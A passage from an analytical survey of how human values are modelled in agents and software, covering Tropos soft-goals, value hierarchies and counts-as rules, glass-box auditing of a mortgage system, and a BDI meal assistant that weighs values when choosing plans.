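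| Discussing designers' conflicts with stakeholders with whoever ordered the system | Not at all | No |
| Stating what values amount to in the case | To some extent | Yes, if values count as goals |
| Justifying decisions by values | To some extent | To some extent |
| Exposing conflicts and addressing them with stakeholders | Not at all | To some extent |

They differ most over conflicts between values. The milder verdict is probably based on a workaround that the authors describe, in which a modeller draws a broader value above two others and shows that one supports it and the other hinders it. The authors admit that this fails for values that people hold for their own sake, since no broader value can be put above them. The workaround also doesn't help bring stakeholders into the discussion, so the harsher verdict seems better.

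The case is thin evidence for anything beyond Tropos. It covers one system, and the paper does not give the number of interviewees. Most interviewees knew existing conference software and had held several of the roles, so, as the paper acknowledges, someone speaking as a reviewer may have been thinking as an author. The designers had also been authors, reviewers and chairs, and they shared many of their interviewees' values. This made the study easy to run but a poor test of what happens when designers and stakeholders disagree, which was the problem at Facebook. The team also assumed that the conference had already chosen blind reviewing, so its organizers had largely settled the dispute between authors and reviewers before anyone used the software.

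### The argument for a separate entity

The case against soft-goals does not depend on the interviews alone. It has four premises:

1. A value is an evaluation, a general judgement that something is good, while a goal is a state that someone is trying to reach.
2. An actor can meet a soft-goal well enough, and failing to meet it is not in itself a moral wrong.
3. People do feel the violation of a value as a moral wrong.
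4. Tropos cannot state a conflict between two equally abstract values.

A designer who records values as soft-goals therefore loses the judgement that something is good, the demand that people should pursue it, and the conflicts. Detweiler and his colleagues conclude that the model needs a separate entity for values.

They take the distinction between values and goals from the cognitive scientists Maria Miceli and Cristiano Castelfranchi, and others have drawn it independently. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, treats goals as ways we want the world to be and says we use values to select them. But Miceli and Castelfranchi (1989), in *A cognitive approach to values*, draw the distinction less sharply than this use of their work suggests. They hold that values are a kind of evaluation, in which people judge something good without specifying what it is good for, but they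 also call a value a "borderline mental object" and explain its social function by a kinship between values and goals.

The moral premises are weaker. They fit privacy and fairness well, but the case study's list of values includes the publishers' profit, and few people would feel that a year of disappointing sales was a moral wrong. Failing to meet a goal can also wrong someone. A programme chair who accidentally reveals a reviewer's name has failed at an ordinary goal, and the reviewer has good reason to feel wronged. Moral weight therefore distinguishes some values and some goals from the rest, but it doesn't separate values from goals as neatly as the argument needs.

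The premise about conflicts is true of Tropos, but it only shows that the notation lacks a "conflicts with" link between soft-goals. Adding that link would not require a new entity.

A good practical argument remains for modelling values separately from goals. In a Tropos diagram, a soft-goal for privacy looks just like a soft-goal for convenience. Engineers routinely trade soft-goals against each other, and the notation doesn't show that they owe somebody an explanation for trading away privacy. A separate symbol for values would show this. Detweiler and his colleagues want each value in the model to be linked to the people who hold it, the norms and goals it gives rise to, and the values it conflicts with, and to be marked with its importance to those people. They did not redraw the conference system this way, and they left the formal framework to future work. For the agent itself, they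 pointed to an existing architecture by Antunes and Coelho, in which values drive the agent's choices alongside beliefs and goals.

### Values as goals inside the agent

In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view and put values into agents as goals. They object that in earlier work, programmers attach values to actions or plans as labels, and the agent never reasons about what the labels mean. They want a "value-aware" agent that explicitly represents what its values mean in practice, so that it can judge the state of the system by them.

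They rely on Schwartz's definition of values as desirable goals. Treating values as goals is common, and the review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) lists goals among the established ways to represent values. But Schwartz also describes values as concepts or beliefs that guide how people evaluate events, so Detweiler's side could cite him as well.

They hold that a value is abstract, but the goal that expresses it depends on the context. For example, gender equality becomes equal pay and promotion for equal work in the workplace, and an even division of chores at home. Montes and colleagues agree that an ordinary AI goal, which is either true or false, is too crude to express a value. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree, and give each goal a threshold at which the agent is satisfied.

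Their example is economic equality, which the agent measures by the Gini index, a number $G$ that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. Suppose, for illustration, that the degree of satisfaction is $s = 1 - G$ and that the agent acts whenever $s$ falls below its threshold $t$. An agent that values equality highly might have $t = 0.7$ and act when $G$ exceeds 0.3, while one that values it little might have $t = 0.4$ and act only when $G$ exceeds 0.6.

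Agents can use such goals to judge norms as well as actions. An agent works out or simulates what would happen under a proposed norm and checks how far the outcome satisfies its goals. The agents then negotiate over which norms to adopt. Montes and colleagues contrast this with value-sensitive design, where a human designer writes the norms outside the system.

A longer, undated version of *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* brings the two sides closer together by making the goals permanent. An ordinary goal disappears once the agent has achieved it, but these goals continue to rank every state of the system, from complete neglect of the value to perfect compliance. They therefore function as evaluations. In the manuscript, agents don't have values themselves, only goals that stand in for values, and only people can connect the two.

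Both sides accept that a value is more than any particular goal. They disagree about what to put in the software, largely because they have different readers in mind. Detweiler's value entity is for people who need to see whose privacy is at stake and argue about what privacy requires, but it gives a program nothing to compute. The agent with a Gini index can compute, and it can respond to situations its designers did not foresee. However, it cannot detect that the index might be a poor measure of what people meant by equality, and it has no representation of wrongdoing. It corrects a shortfall when it is below its threshold and treats the value as satisfied when it is above, even if the people it serves are dissatisfied.

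More is lost when someone chooses the goals. Montes and colleagues take no position yet on how, or from whom, an agent's designers obtain its values. In the longer version, the designer alone decides what each value means. They defend this as a way to keep control in human hands, though they expect it to be the most controversial part of any future model. Human control does little to reassure users if the people in control are those who decided in 2009 what openness meant.

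### Keeping the value above the goal

Nardine Osman, who co-wrote the goal-based proposal, has since moved partway towards Detweiler's position. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents values as a graph $V = (N, E, I)$. The nodes $N$ are either abstract labels, such as "fairness", or properties that a program can check. The edges $E$ run from more general nodes to more specific ones, with the checkable properties always at the bottom, and $I$ records how important each node is.

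Osman and d'Inverno developed the idea with uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, since they did not want members who asked for help and never offered any. A community supporting older people found this rule unsuitable, because the older members usually only asked for help, and instead understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. In the graph, both meanings are below the same label. Osman and d'Inverno concede that a machine might need only the properties, but they keep the labels so that people can deliberate about what a value means and revise it.

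Their treatment of importance is less convincing. They require a general node's importance to be an average of the importance of the nodes directly beneath it. If fairness has one reading, rated 0.8, and a second community adds another, rated 0.2, the importance of fairness drops to 0.5, even though nobody cares less about fairness. The edges show only which node is more general, so no edge can represent a conflict between two values, the same gap as in Tropos.

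Requirements engineers have worked on that gap more directly. The survey *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (2021) repeats Detweiler's point that engineers need a separate notation for values to detect conflicts between them. *HM-Req* (2026), a framework for systems that monitor people, lets engineers attach a value to each requirement for each stakeholder and briefly state why. It then computes a conflict score from the correlations between the 56 specific values in Schwartz's original list, such as authority and freedom. In one example, a shop-floor worker and a manager score 0.55, in the top quarter of possible scores. HM-Req can therefore compare abstract values directly, which Tropos could not do. But the score is based on how the values relate in general, so somebody still has to ask the worker and the manager whether they disagree about this requirement.

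Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*. They cite Detweiler and his colleagues for a dedicated notation, but use it to write "normative goals", each labelled with the principle it serves, such as autonomy. Their software translates these and the system's other goals into rules and searches for situations in which the rules conflict. They tried it on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. It found a conflict when a patient reduces her consent while the system is tracking her vital signs outdoors, because one rule requires the tracking to stop and another requires it to continue.

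Two requirements experts and the system's engineer then negotiated a solution. The engineer insisted that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the network transmits it, and they dropped the requirement restricting outdoor tracking after a change of consent. Silva Junior and colleagues present this as a preliminary sign that their method helps people negotiate conflicts. The method exposed a conflict that a designer could easily have missed, but no patient took part in negotiating what a patient's withdrawal of consent should mean.

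## Translating values into norms and requirements

The engineers of the body-sensor network had to decide what a patient's autonomy required of their system. Van de Poel had proposed the value hierarchy in 2013 as a tool for such decisions. It puts values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Norms describe what it takes to respect or pursue a value in a given setting, and requirements are precise enough to build and test.

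Each step down from values to norms to requirements specifies the item above it, adding detail from the context until the result can guide a design. Each lower item exists for the sake of the one above. Designers can start at either end. If they inherit requirements with no stated values, they can recover the norms and values behind each requirement by asking what it is for.

### Housing for laying hens

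Van de Poel's example is the battery cage. Engineers first designed these cages for economic efficiency, with requirements on egg production and feed. When animal welfare also became a design value, it had to be defined for hens. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural surroundings, described hens' needs. These needs suggested the norms that a hen should have enough living space, a nest to lay in, somewhere to scratch and bathe in dust, and a perch.

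Governments then turned the norms into measurements. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a report on a lecture by Van de Poel, gives two for living space. Each hen must have at least 450 cm² of floor, less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and at least 65% of the area must have a height of 40 cm. The height is required for the sake of living space, which is itself required for the sake of welfare.

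The idea of welfare does not determine whether the requirement should be 450 cm², 500 or 2,000. Specification therefore takes judgement and knowledge of the field rather than deduction, and more than one result is often defensible. Van de Poel holds that a specification is adequate if each norm is a fitting response to the value and the norms together are enough to respond to it properly. A cage with plenty of floor space but no nest would fall short of welfare as the ethologists describe it. Even when the value is sound, each step from it to the numerical requirements needs its own justification.

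The lecture report argues that the three levels leave out the choice of a conception of the value, and proposes a fourth level for it. The ethologists took welfare to mean meeting a hen's natural needs. In a note to his 2013 chapter, Van de Poel grants that one could instead ask how the animals feel, measured for example by their stress, and that philosophers might doubt whether nature is the right standard. The extra level is a good idea because the norms and requirements below it depend on this choice, and a critic who sees only requirements in centimetres cannot challenge it.

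Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, apply the hierarchy to AI systems. In their example, stakeholders take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. Consent then requires users to opt in explicitly, and confidentiality requires homomorphic encryption, which lets a program compute on data without decrypting it. They also repeat Van de Poel's list of ways in which a lower item can serve a higher one: as a means to it, as a goal that contributes to it, as something that makes it possible without contributing directly, or as the removal of an obstacle. The list is useful because anyone who calls erasure a means to privacy, for example, has to explain how it works as one.

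### Counts-as rules

Agent researchers had encountered a similar problem when studying institutions. In *From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions*, Grossi and Frank Dignum explain that institutions state their norms abstractly so that they can cover many situations over time without amendment. The norms therefore leave out concrete details that matter when the institution operates, and an agent told to "treat customers fairly" has nothing it can check.

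Researchers filled this gap with counts-as rules, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C". The philosopher John Searle used the form to explain social institutions, and the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot formalised it in the 1990s. For example, raising a hand counts as a bid in an auction, but as asking to speak in a classroom. A norm that bidders must pay what they bid can then govern raised hands without mentioning them. In symbols, the rule is $X \sqsubseteq_C Y$, meaning that every case of $X$ in context $C$ is a case of $Y$. Counts-as rules are constitutive norms, and programmers can implement them. Huib Aldewereld, Frank Dignum and two others presented work on making norms concrete at the 2010 Toronto conference where Detweiler and his colleagues presented their workshop paper on values and goals.

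The value hierarchy fitted this work well because agent researchers already had a logic for statements that one thing counts as another in a given context. Van de Poel uses a similar statement in lecture slides, where he tests a specification by asking whether meeting the requirements would "count as an instance of respecting" the value.

However, a counts-as rule about a moral value, unlike one about auctions, is a claim that could be wrong. An auction house can make a raised hand a bid simply by adopting a rule, but a government cannot make 450 cm² of space adequate for a hen that way, because the hen may still suffer. Inside a program, the two kinds of rule look exactly the same.

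### Value-sensitive software development

In *Design for values in software development*, Aldewereld, Dignum and Tan (2015) applied the hierarchy to software engineering in a framework they named value-sensitive software development. Aldewereld and Dignum explain the reason for it in *Social Responsibility in System Design*. Developers translate values into requirements at the start of a project and then work only from the requirements, so they lose sight of the values and lose the chance to translate them differently later.

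The framework describes a system from three views. The value view contains the values, norms and procedures, and largely overlaps with Van de Poel's hierarchy. The domain view covers the setting, including existing systems. The modelling view contains the architecture, which treats the software as an organisation of services, such as a payment service. Each view goes from an abstract level, which leaves out most of the context, to a concrete level and then to the implementation.

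Aldewereld and Dignum illustrate this with a website for online courses at Delft. The site must ask users' permission before storing a cookie, to protect their privacy, and read pages aloud for people with visual impairments, to support equality. If the university replaced the website with a tablet app that does not use cookies, a team with only the list of requirements might just delete the one about cookies. Recording the links between values and requirements would let the team trace that requirement back to privacy and derive new ones, such as a secure connection for registration and anonymised communication afterwards.

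Their redesign assumes that the user owns the tablet and is responsible for its security. This would not hold in a family that shares one. Explicit links help a team find such an assumption, but somebody still has to question it. Aldewereld and Dignum presented the framework as a first step and left formalising the links and verifying finished systems to later work.

### One value and two reminder agents

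Suppose an agent reminds an elderly man to take his heart medicine and can message his daughter. For the sake of his health, it must tell her about missed doses whenever privacy allows. To specify when privacy allows this, its designers could define privacy as control or as contextual integrity, two conceptions from Van de Poel's health app.

| | Privacy as control | Privacy as contextual integrity |
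|---|---|---|
| Norm | His health information goes only to people he has chosen | Relatives may learn that he is in danger, but not about his daily habits |
| Counts-as rule | In his home, sending only what he agreed to counts as respecting privacy | In his home, sending only warnings of danger counts as respecting privacy |
| Requirement | No message leaves without a current entry in the consent log for this relative and this kind of event | No message leaves unless he has missed two doses in a row and ignored a reminder for 30 minutes |
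| He has never agreed to messages, misses two doses and does not respond | The agent stays silent | The agent alerts his daughter |
| He has agreed to messages about every missed dose, and misses one | The agent tells his daughter | The agent stays silent |

A tester can check either requirement by setting up the log, simulating missed doses and watching for outgoing messages, but the designers can't learn from these tests which rule the man would want. Both translations are defensible. The consent rule would suit him if he would rather run a risk than have his family watch him, and the danger rule would suit him if he had never opened the settings. Neither rule is stricter overall, since each forbids a message that the other permits.

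Silva Junior and colleagues found a similar clash in the body-sensor network. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver if the patient asks it to stop monitoring while the risk to her health is high. Another blocks the notification if she also asks for privacy and has not agreed to the alert. They write the rules in a small language close to English, using "when" for the trigger, "then" for the response, "unless" for exceptions and "within" for deadlines. Their tool distinguishes a rule that always leads to a violation of some other rule from a pair that, like these two, clashes only in certain situations.

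The software produces the rules from goals by fixed templates, so an engineer can trace each rule back to its goal. But people still write the goals, and meaning can slip at that point too. One goal says in words that the system may monitor only the vital signs the patient has authorised. The formula beside it is:

$$\forall s \in Sensors: (ConsentStatus = Full \wedge s \notin AuthorizedSensors) \Rightarrow \neg Monitor(s)$$

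Taken literally, this formula restricts nothing when the patient has given only partial consent, which is when the restriction matters most. The model has a separate task for partial consent, so the finished system may well behave properly. But a doctor or lawyer who read only the sentence would misjudge what the formula requires.

### The glass box

These methods help people who are building a system, but regulators and customers often face a finished one that they cannot inspect. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) lists several reasons why: the algorithm may be hard to explain, the owner may want to protect trade secrets, and revealing the inputs may violate someone's privacy. Human decisions can be opaque as well, and societies deal with them through audits, contracts and monitoring. The group, which includes Frank and Virginia Dignum, applies the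 same idea to AI by placing a "glass box" of checkable norms around a system to constrain its inputs and outputs.

The method has two stages. In the interpretation stage, designers and stakeholders use counts-as rules to translate values into norms, and then translate the norms into requirements that concern only inputs and outputs. In the observation stage, an auditor checks those requirements by formal verification, simulation or monitoring. In a formal version of the method, the observations determine which basic statements are true, and software works up from these statements through the counts-as rules to find which values the system has followed in each context.

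Their example is a system that decides on mortgages. They distinguish fairness between the bank and the customer, between customers, and over time, since a bank should not change its policy overnight without warning. For the first, they suggest two norms. The bank should lend if the loan is below 70% of what the property would fetch in a forced sale, and it should lend if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income. Under the income norm, the bank may not refuse a customer whose payments are below the limit, but it may lend to a rich customer whose payments are above it.

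Privacy can conflict with the bank's wish for information. A couple may be expecting a child and planning to work part-time, which would cut their income to 75% of what it is now. Payments that take 25% of their income today would then take a third. The bank would like to know this, but the couple may consider it private. As a compromise, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that customers give the bank the same information they give the tax agency and nothing more. The corresponding requirement is easy to check because it concerns only which data enter the system.

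A norm in the glass box must be quick to check and need few resources, which rules out some norms that are easy to build into a system. A bank can train a neural network on its past decisions so that it treats similar cases alike, but checking that its decisions never differ too much between similar cases means comparing many applicants. The norms must also be neither too strict nor too loose. If a norm caps mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate, the cap is 6% when that rate is 4%, but when the rate falls to zero, the bank can charge no interest. Setting the cap two percentage points above the central bank's rate avoids this, but may do little to guarantee fairness.

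The norm for fairness between customers has a more serious problem. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that customers in the same five-year age bracket, whose monthly incomes differ by no more than $100, should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. Suppose that people of the same age apply for equal loans, with monthly incomes of $3,000, $3,100 and so on up to $6,000. Each must get the same decision as the next, so all of them must get the same decision. If the richest qualifies under the 30% norm, the bank has to lend to the poorest as well. The group offers its figures only as illustrations, but the example shows that a norm that is reasonable for any two customers can have absurd results when applied to a long series of them.

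### What compliance proves

If an auditor monitors the bank for a year and finds no violation, this proves that the recorded inputs and outputs met the requirements. Formal verification, where feasible, could extend the proof to every input that the model of the system covers. To conclude that the bank was fair, the auditor also needs the premise that meeting these requirements counts as fairness in this context. That premise comes from the interpretation stage, and observation cannot confirm it. Aler Tubella and colleagues say that the check approximates compliance with the value. They also speak of a guarantee, but it holds only for the chosen interpretation.

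Some failures can also pass through the box unnoticed. Where people deduct medical costs from their taxes, tax records may reveal an illness, so a system could satisfy the privacy requirement and still use health information to refuse a loan. Other values depend on how someone does a task as well as on the result. Aizenberg and van den Hoven discuss a care robot that lifts patients out of bed. An auditor could confirm that it lifts at a safe angle and speed, but a human carer who lifts patients also builds a relationship in which they are honest about their symptoms. Unless someone writes a norm for that relationship, the robot could pass the audit without it.

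The method has an advantage over inspecting a system's internals. An auditor can apply the same requirements to a neural network and a rule-based agent and compare the two, or test one system against the bank's interpretation of fairness and then the customer's. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) builds on the method to assess how far a system fulfils its stated values, continuously if necessary. This serves some of the purposes of transparency without requiring access to the code.

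However, people can trust clear results more than they should. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes a different "Glassbox", which encodes normative choices in an inspectable network of probabilities. The paper describes a risk that also applies here. If the wrong people specify the network, or specify it badly, the error passes unnoticed through the rest of the system, and institutions may trust the audited result more than a bare answer from a language model. As a remedy, people can examine and challenge an explicit structure, provided they have the standing to do so.

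### When translations compete

The most basic objection is that a value doesn't determine which norms follow from it, so designers could choose whichever translation suits them. Suppose an employer wants to hire fairly, and 100 people apply from each of two groups, with 60 qualified in one group and 30 in the other. If the employer hires all the qualified applicants and no one else, it treats equally qualified people alike, a standard known as equal odds. But it hires 60% of one group and 30% of the other, which violates demographic parity, the standard that both groups should be hired at the same rate. The employer can achieve parity only by rejecting qualified people or hiring unqualified ones. Both standards appear in the research literature as measures of fairness, so a designer told only to make hiring fair could choose either.

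Van de Poel adds that such metrics have no clear connection to philosophical accounts of justice and ignore parts of justice, such as fair procedure. He advises designers to start from the fairness concerns in the case at hand and to move back and forth between general conceptions and particular metrics. His main reply to the objection is that the hierarchy can show where people disagree, even though it cannot choose between translations. Two parties might share a conception of privacy but disagree about a norm, or accept the norm but disagree about a number. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute, he suggests drawing up each stakeholder's hierarchy to find out. This helps people who have to reach an agreement, but it does little to stop a company from publishing its hierarchy and then ignoring complaints.

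Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures* that it is still uncertain whether value-sensitive design can guide binding decisions in advance when people hold different values. They write about government data-sharing, where citizens may have to live with the way officials prefer to translate values into norms and requirements.

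A counts-as rule specifies the context in which it holds, but the agent still has to recognise that context. The reminder agent's danger rule assumes an ordinary family, and would be harmful if the man had moved to get away from his daughter. In *CAVA*, McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues propose that agents reason about values by weighing arguments in context, since several strategies may be valid and the values behind them may conflict.

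### Conflict and change

Calculation is a fragile way for designers to settle a conflict between two values, as Van de Poel's slides show. The slides compare three designs, each scored for privacy and explainability, and give privacy a weight of 3 and explainability a weight of 2.

| Design | Privacy score | Explainability score | Total with weights 3 and 2 | Total with equal weights of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
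| A | 5 | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 16 | 21 |

Design A ranks first in his example. The last column, added here, shows that C ranks first by a wide margin if the two values have equal weight. The numbers make the decision look objective, although it depends on weights that somebody chose.

Respecifying the conflicting values is often better. For example, privacy may conflict with explaining a decision to the person concerned if it means collecting no personal information, but the conflict may disappear if it means collecting data only with that person's consent. Van de Poel warns that designers can take this too far, since they can remove almost any conflict by making a value less demanding. As one safeguard, he suggests looking for a broader value behind both, such as moral autonomy, and checking that the new specifications still serve it.

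Silva Junior and colleagues separate "hard" ethics, such as safety and certification, from "soft" ethics, such as autonomy, privacy and fairness, and leave only the soft kind open to negotiation. This keeps engineers from compromising safety, but it also decides many disputes in advance. If the caregiver's alert is classified as safety and the patient's refusal as privacy, the alert overrides the refusal without negotiation.

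Translations also go out of date. Van de Poel distinguishes five kinds of change: a new value emerges, an existing value becomes relevant to a technology, values gain or lose importance relative to each other, people understand a value differently, or its specification changes. The specification of a ship's safety, for instance, differs between steel and composite hulls. From 1988, European rules required 450 cm² per hen in new battery cages. *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999) then required at least 750 cm² per hen in "enriched" cages, which also have a nest and a perch, and the EU decided to phase out the older cages by 2012. A monitor still using the old figure would have approved cages that the law no longer allowed.

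Requirements are easier to revise when their links to values are explicit. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022), which explains an engineering standard for ethical design, describes a numbered chain from each core value to the system requirements. Developers keep this chain in a "value register" and can extend it into the finished product. When a value or its meaning changes, they can find every requirement that depends on it. Somebody still has to notice the change, because a monitor that checks only the existing requirements will not detect it.

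At Van de Poel's lecture in 2018, an audience member asked whether someone who cared about hens should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said that his approach does not cover it. The designers of the reminder agent could likewise specify privacy with great care and never ask whether the man wants a machine to watch him take his pills. Others asked whether the approach would work for whole sociotechnical systems, because the hierarchy breaks values down into requirements for components, but one can judge only at the system level whether a design has realised a value. Van de Poel first answered that specifying values would probably still work but assessing the result might be harder.

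## Using values to choose an agent's plans

In van de Poel's hierarchy, people settle what a value requires before a system runs. But a care robot makes choices several times a day, in circumstances its designers can't list beforehand. Cranefield and colleagues therefore built a version of the hierarchy into a BDI agent, which weighs values whenever it picks a plan. They cite value-sensitive design for the idea and test it on the meal assistant that must choose between toast, a frozen meal and pizza.

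They wanted one mechanism to cover unrelated decisions. Their example is a man who is trying to lose weight but eats cake on his birthday. He can reasonably put enjoyment first when choosing what to eat that day, but he could still consider his health when choosing how to travel, and walk to the shop for the cake instead of driving.

### The value tree and the goal-plan tree

The value tree starts from the robot's main value, supporting its user. Below this are self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence, three of Schwartz's broad groups of values. These lead to four concrete values: following the user's wishes (called "desire" in the calculations), health, wealth and sustainability. Each concrete value leads to a goal, such as serving a healthy meal or a cheap one.

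The goal-plan tree contains the agent's options. Each goal has below it the plans that could achieve it, and the agent needs only one of them. A plan is divided into sub-goals, all of which the agent must achieve. The goal that the user eats has a single plan with three sub-goals: choose a meal, prepare it and consume it.

Programmers mark the plans with numbers for their effects on the four values. Choosing pizza adds 20 to desire, for example, and eating it takes 5 from health. The multinational pizza company, which the authors call "evil", is less sustainable than the local firm. Fetching the local pizza on foot adds 4 to health, presumably because the user goes too, but this is possible only in good weather. Adding up the effects along each route gives these totals:

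| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Local pizza, on foot | +20 | −1 | −20 | +10 |
| Local pizza, by car | +20 | −5 | −20 | +7 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |

### How much a value matters now

Each value $v$ has a target, $T(v)$, and a value state, $S(v)$, measured on the same scale. The state measures how satisfied the user currently feels the value is. The agent's actions raise or lower the state, which also decays over time, so a value becomes more urgent if nothing satisfies it for a while. For instance, someone who has gone without coffee for days has a low state for pleasure. Cranefield and colleagues do not specify the rate of decay but apply the same decay function to every concrete value. A broader value decays only if all the values below it do. For simplicity,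 the targets stay constant.

The current importance of a value combines this shortfall with the value's salience, $sal(v,g)$, a number for how much the value bears on the goal $g$:

$$CI(v) = sal(v,g) \times f(T(v) - S(v))$$

Programmers can choose the function $f$. The implementation uses $f(x) = (\max\{x, 0\})^2$, so a value that has reached its target has no importance, and doubling a shortfall quadruples the value's importance. With a salience of 1, shortfalls of 20 and 40 give importances of 400 and 1,600. Priorities can therefore change without anyone ranking the values again. Money may be highly salient to preparing a meal, but it will hardly affect the choice if the user's wealth is well above its target.

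The agent looks for the course of action that minimises the total importance of all the values:

$$\sum_{v \in V} sal(v,g) \times (\max\{T(v) - S(v), 0\})^2$$

Here $S(v)$ has to mean the state after the meal. The state before the meal is the same whatever the agent chooses, so there would be nothing to minimise.

### Why the agent searches the whole tree

An agent that settled one sub-goal at a time would choose badly. At the first sub-goal, choosing a meal, the only marked effects are on desire, so pizza would look best whenever desire was below its target. The drawbacks appear later in the tree, when the agent prepares the meal and the user eats it. The choices also depend on each other, since an agent that has chosen a frozen meal cannot then make toast.

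Cranefield and colleagues therefore translate the tree into a constraint problem, in which a program called a solver must satisfy a set of conditions while making some quantity as small as possible. The conditions are as follows:

1. Every goal has one switch per plan, set to 0 or 1, and exactly one of them is 1.
2. A goal takes on the effects of the plan that is switched on, and that plan's preconditions must hold.
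3. A plan's effects are the sum of the effects of its sub-goals, unless a programmer has marked the plan itself.
4. Shared variables for the food and the provider keep the choices consistent across the tree.
5. Where the effects depend on the weather, the solver takes their average, weighted by probability.

The solver returns the best setting of the switches. The agent then runs as usual, except that each plan has an extra precondition that the solver chose it. If the chosen plan fails, the agent can try one the solver did not choose. Programmers mark the goals that need this treatment, and the underlying agent language, Jason, needs no modification. The meal problem had 194 variables and 370 constraints, and a commercial solver solved it in 0.23 seconds on a desktop processor. The paper leaves open how well this would scale to larger problems.

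The solver averages a plan's possible effects before it squares the shortfalls, so it treats a plan with an even chance of raising or lowering health by 40 the same as one that leaves health unchanged. This drawback hardly matters for a walk to the pizzeria, but it would for a robot that managed someone's medicine.

### A simplified example

A plain weighted sum shows how the numbers lead to a choice. This is only an illustration, and leaves out the targets, states and squares of the actual model. Suppose desire has weight $w$ and the other three values have weight 1. If good and bad weather are equally likely, the local pizza's average effects are 20 on desire, −3 on health, −20 on wealth and 8.5 on sustainability. The two leading meals then score:

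$$\text{frozen meal: } 10w + 10 - 7 + 15 = 10w + 18$$

$$\text{local pizza: } 20w - 3 - 20 + 8.5 = 20w - 14.5$$

On the average forecast, pizza scores highest once $w$ exceeds 3.25, so a user whose desires count three times as much as each other value gets a frozen meal, while one whose desires count four times as much gets pizza. The threshold would be 2.9 if the agent knew that the weather would be good, and 3.6 if it knew that the weather would be bad. Toast scores $5w + 9$, always less than the frozen meal, and the multinational's pizza scores $20w - 20$, always less than the local one.

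### The reported results

Cranefield and colleagues tested the full model in a situation where all four values have equal salience and a target of 100. The states are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. They report that the solver chose the local pizza. Working through their formula by hand, with a salience of 1, gives a different answer:

| Meal | Health shortfall | Wealth shortfall | Sustainability shortfall | Sum of squares |
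|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | 40 | 27 | 65 | 6,554 |
| Toast | 60 | 21 | 60 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | 53 | 40 | 71.5 | 9,521 |
| Multinational's pizza | 55 | 30 | 85 | 11,150 |

Desire is above its target before and after every meal, so it adds nothing to any total. The frozen meal leaves a smaller shortfall than the local pizza in each of the other three values, so changing the saliences could not rank the pizza above it either. The published numbers or formula may differ from those in the program, or the paper may misreport the result. It doesn't include enough of the working to tell which.

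The paper also reports that the multinational's pizza wins when wealth is somewhat more important than the other values and sustainability does not matter, because it saves money. It is cheaper than the local pizza, but the frozen meal is cheaper still, and healthier. The multinational's pizza can beat the frozen meal only if desire matters much more than health, a condition the paper doesn't mention. Two other results are easier to reproduce: the frozen meal wins when the values are equally important and equally far below target, and toast wins when wealth overrides everything else.

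The method may still be sound. A solver can minimise the formula, and the formula responds to neglected values. But the only evidence is one scenario with invented numbers, and the main result doesn't follow from those numbers.

### Who sets the numbers

The agent's choice depends on the effects of each plan, the targets, the saliences and the rate of decay. Cranefield and colleagues take the saliences as given and have the programmer write the effects into the program. The programmer therefore still shapes the agent's decisions, but by writing several dozen numbers instead of ordering plans in a file. This is still an improvement, because the assumptions are explicit and users with different priorities can have different targets without anyone rewriting the plans. However, Cranefield and colleagues do not describe asking an elderly person what the numbers should be, and value-sensitive design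 would call for an empirical investigation at this point.

Asking users would not be enough, because the numbers depend on arbitrary units. Suppose a designer measured health on a finer scale, so that every effect on health doubled. In the simplified example, pizza would then need a weight above 4.55 rather than 3.25 to be chosen, even though nobody cared more about health. The designer could correct for this by halving health's weight, but only with some basis other than the numbers for deciding how much a point of health is worth.

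A more basic objection is that values cannot be added up at all. This objection applies less to the full model than to a plain weighted sum. Once desire reaches its target, giving the user more of what he wants cannot make up for poor health, and squaring the shortfalls makes a large one hard to offset. Below the targets, though, the agent still trades every value against every other. If the user has a nut allergy, no amount of pleasure or money saved should count in favour of a meal with nuts. A programmer can make "contains no nuts" a precondition, which removes the meal from the options before the solver compares them. The model is therefore best suited to choices among meals that the norms already permit.

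Other agent researchers have used preferences with less arithmetic. In *Preference-based reasoning in BDI Agent Systems* (2016), Visser, Thangarajah and colleagues let the user of a travel system name a preferred airline or kind of accommodation, and the agent tries to satisfy that preference along with its goal. Users can state such a preference more easily than they can answer a question about points of health. But a preference for an airline doesn't help the agent choose a hotel or a meal, whereas one value can apply to all three choices.

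*Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022) uses CP-nets, which consist of conditional preferences that hold when everything else is equal. For example, a user might prefer pizza to a frozen meal at weekends and the reverse on weekdays. CP-nets need no common scale, but they can leave two options unranked when each is better in some respect, so the agent needs another rule to choose between them. A numerical model always produces an answer, even when the user has no settled view.

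### Can opposed values both matter?

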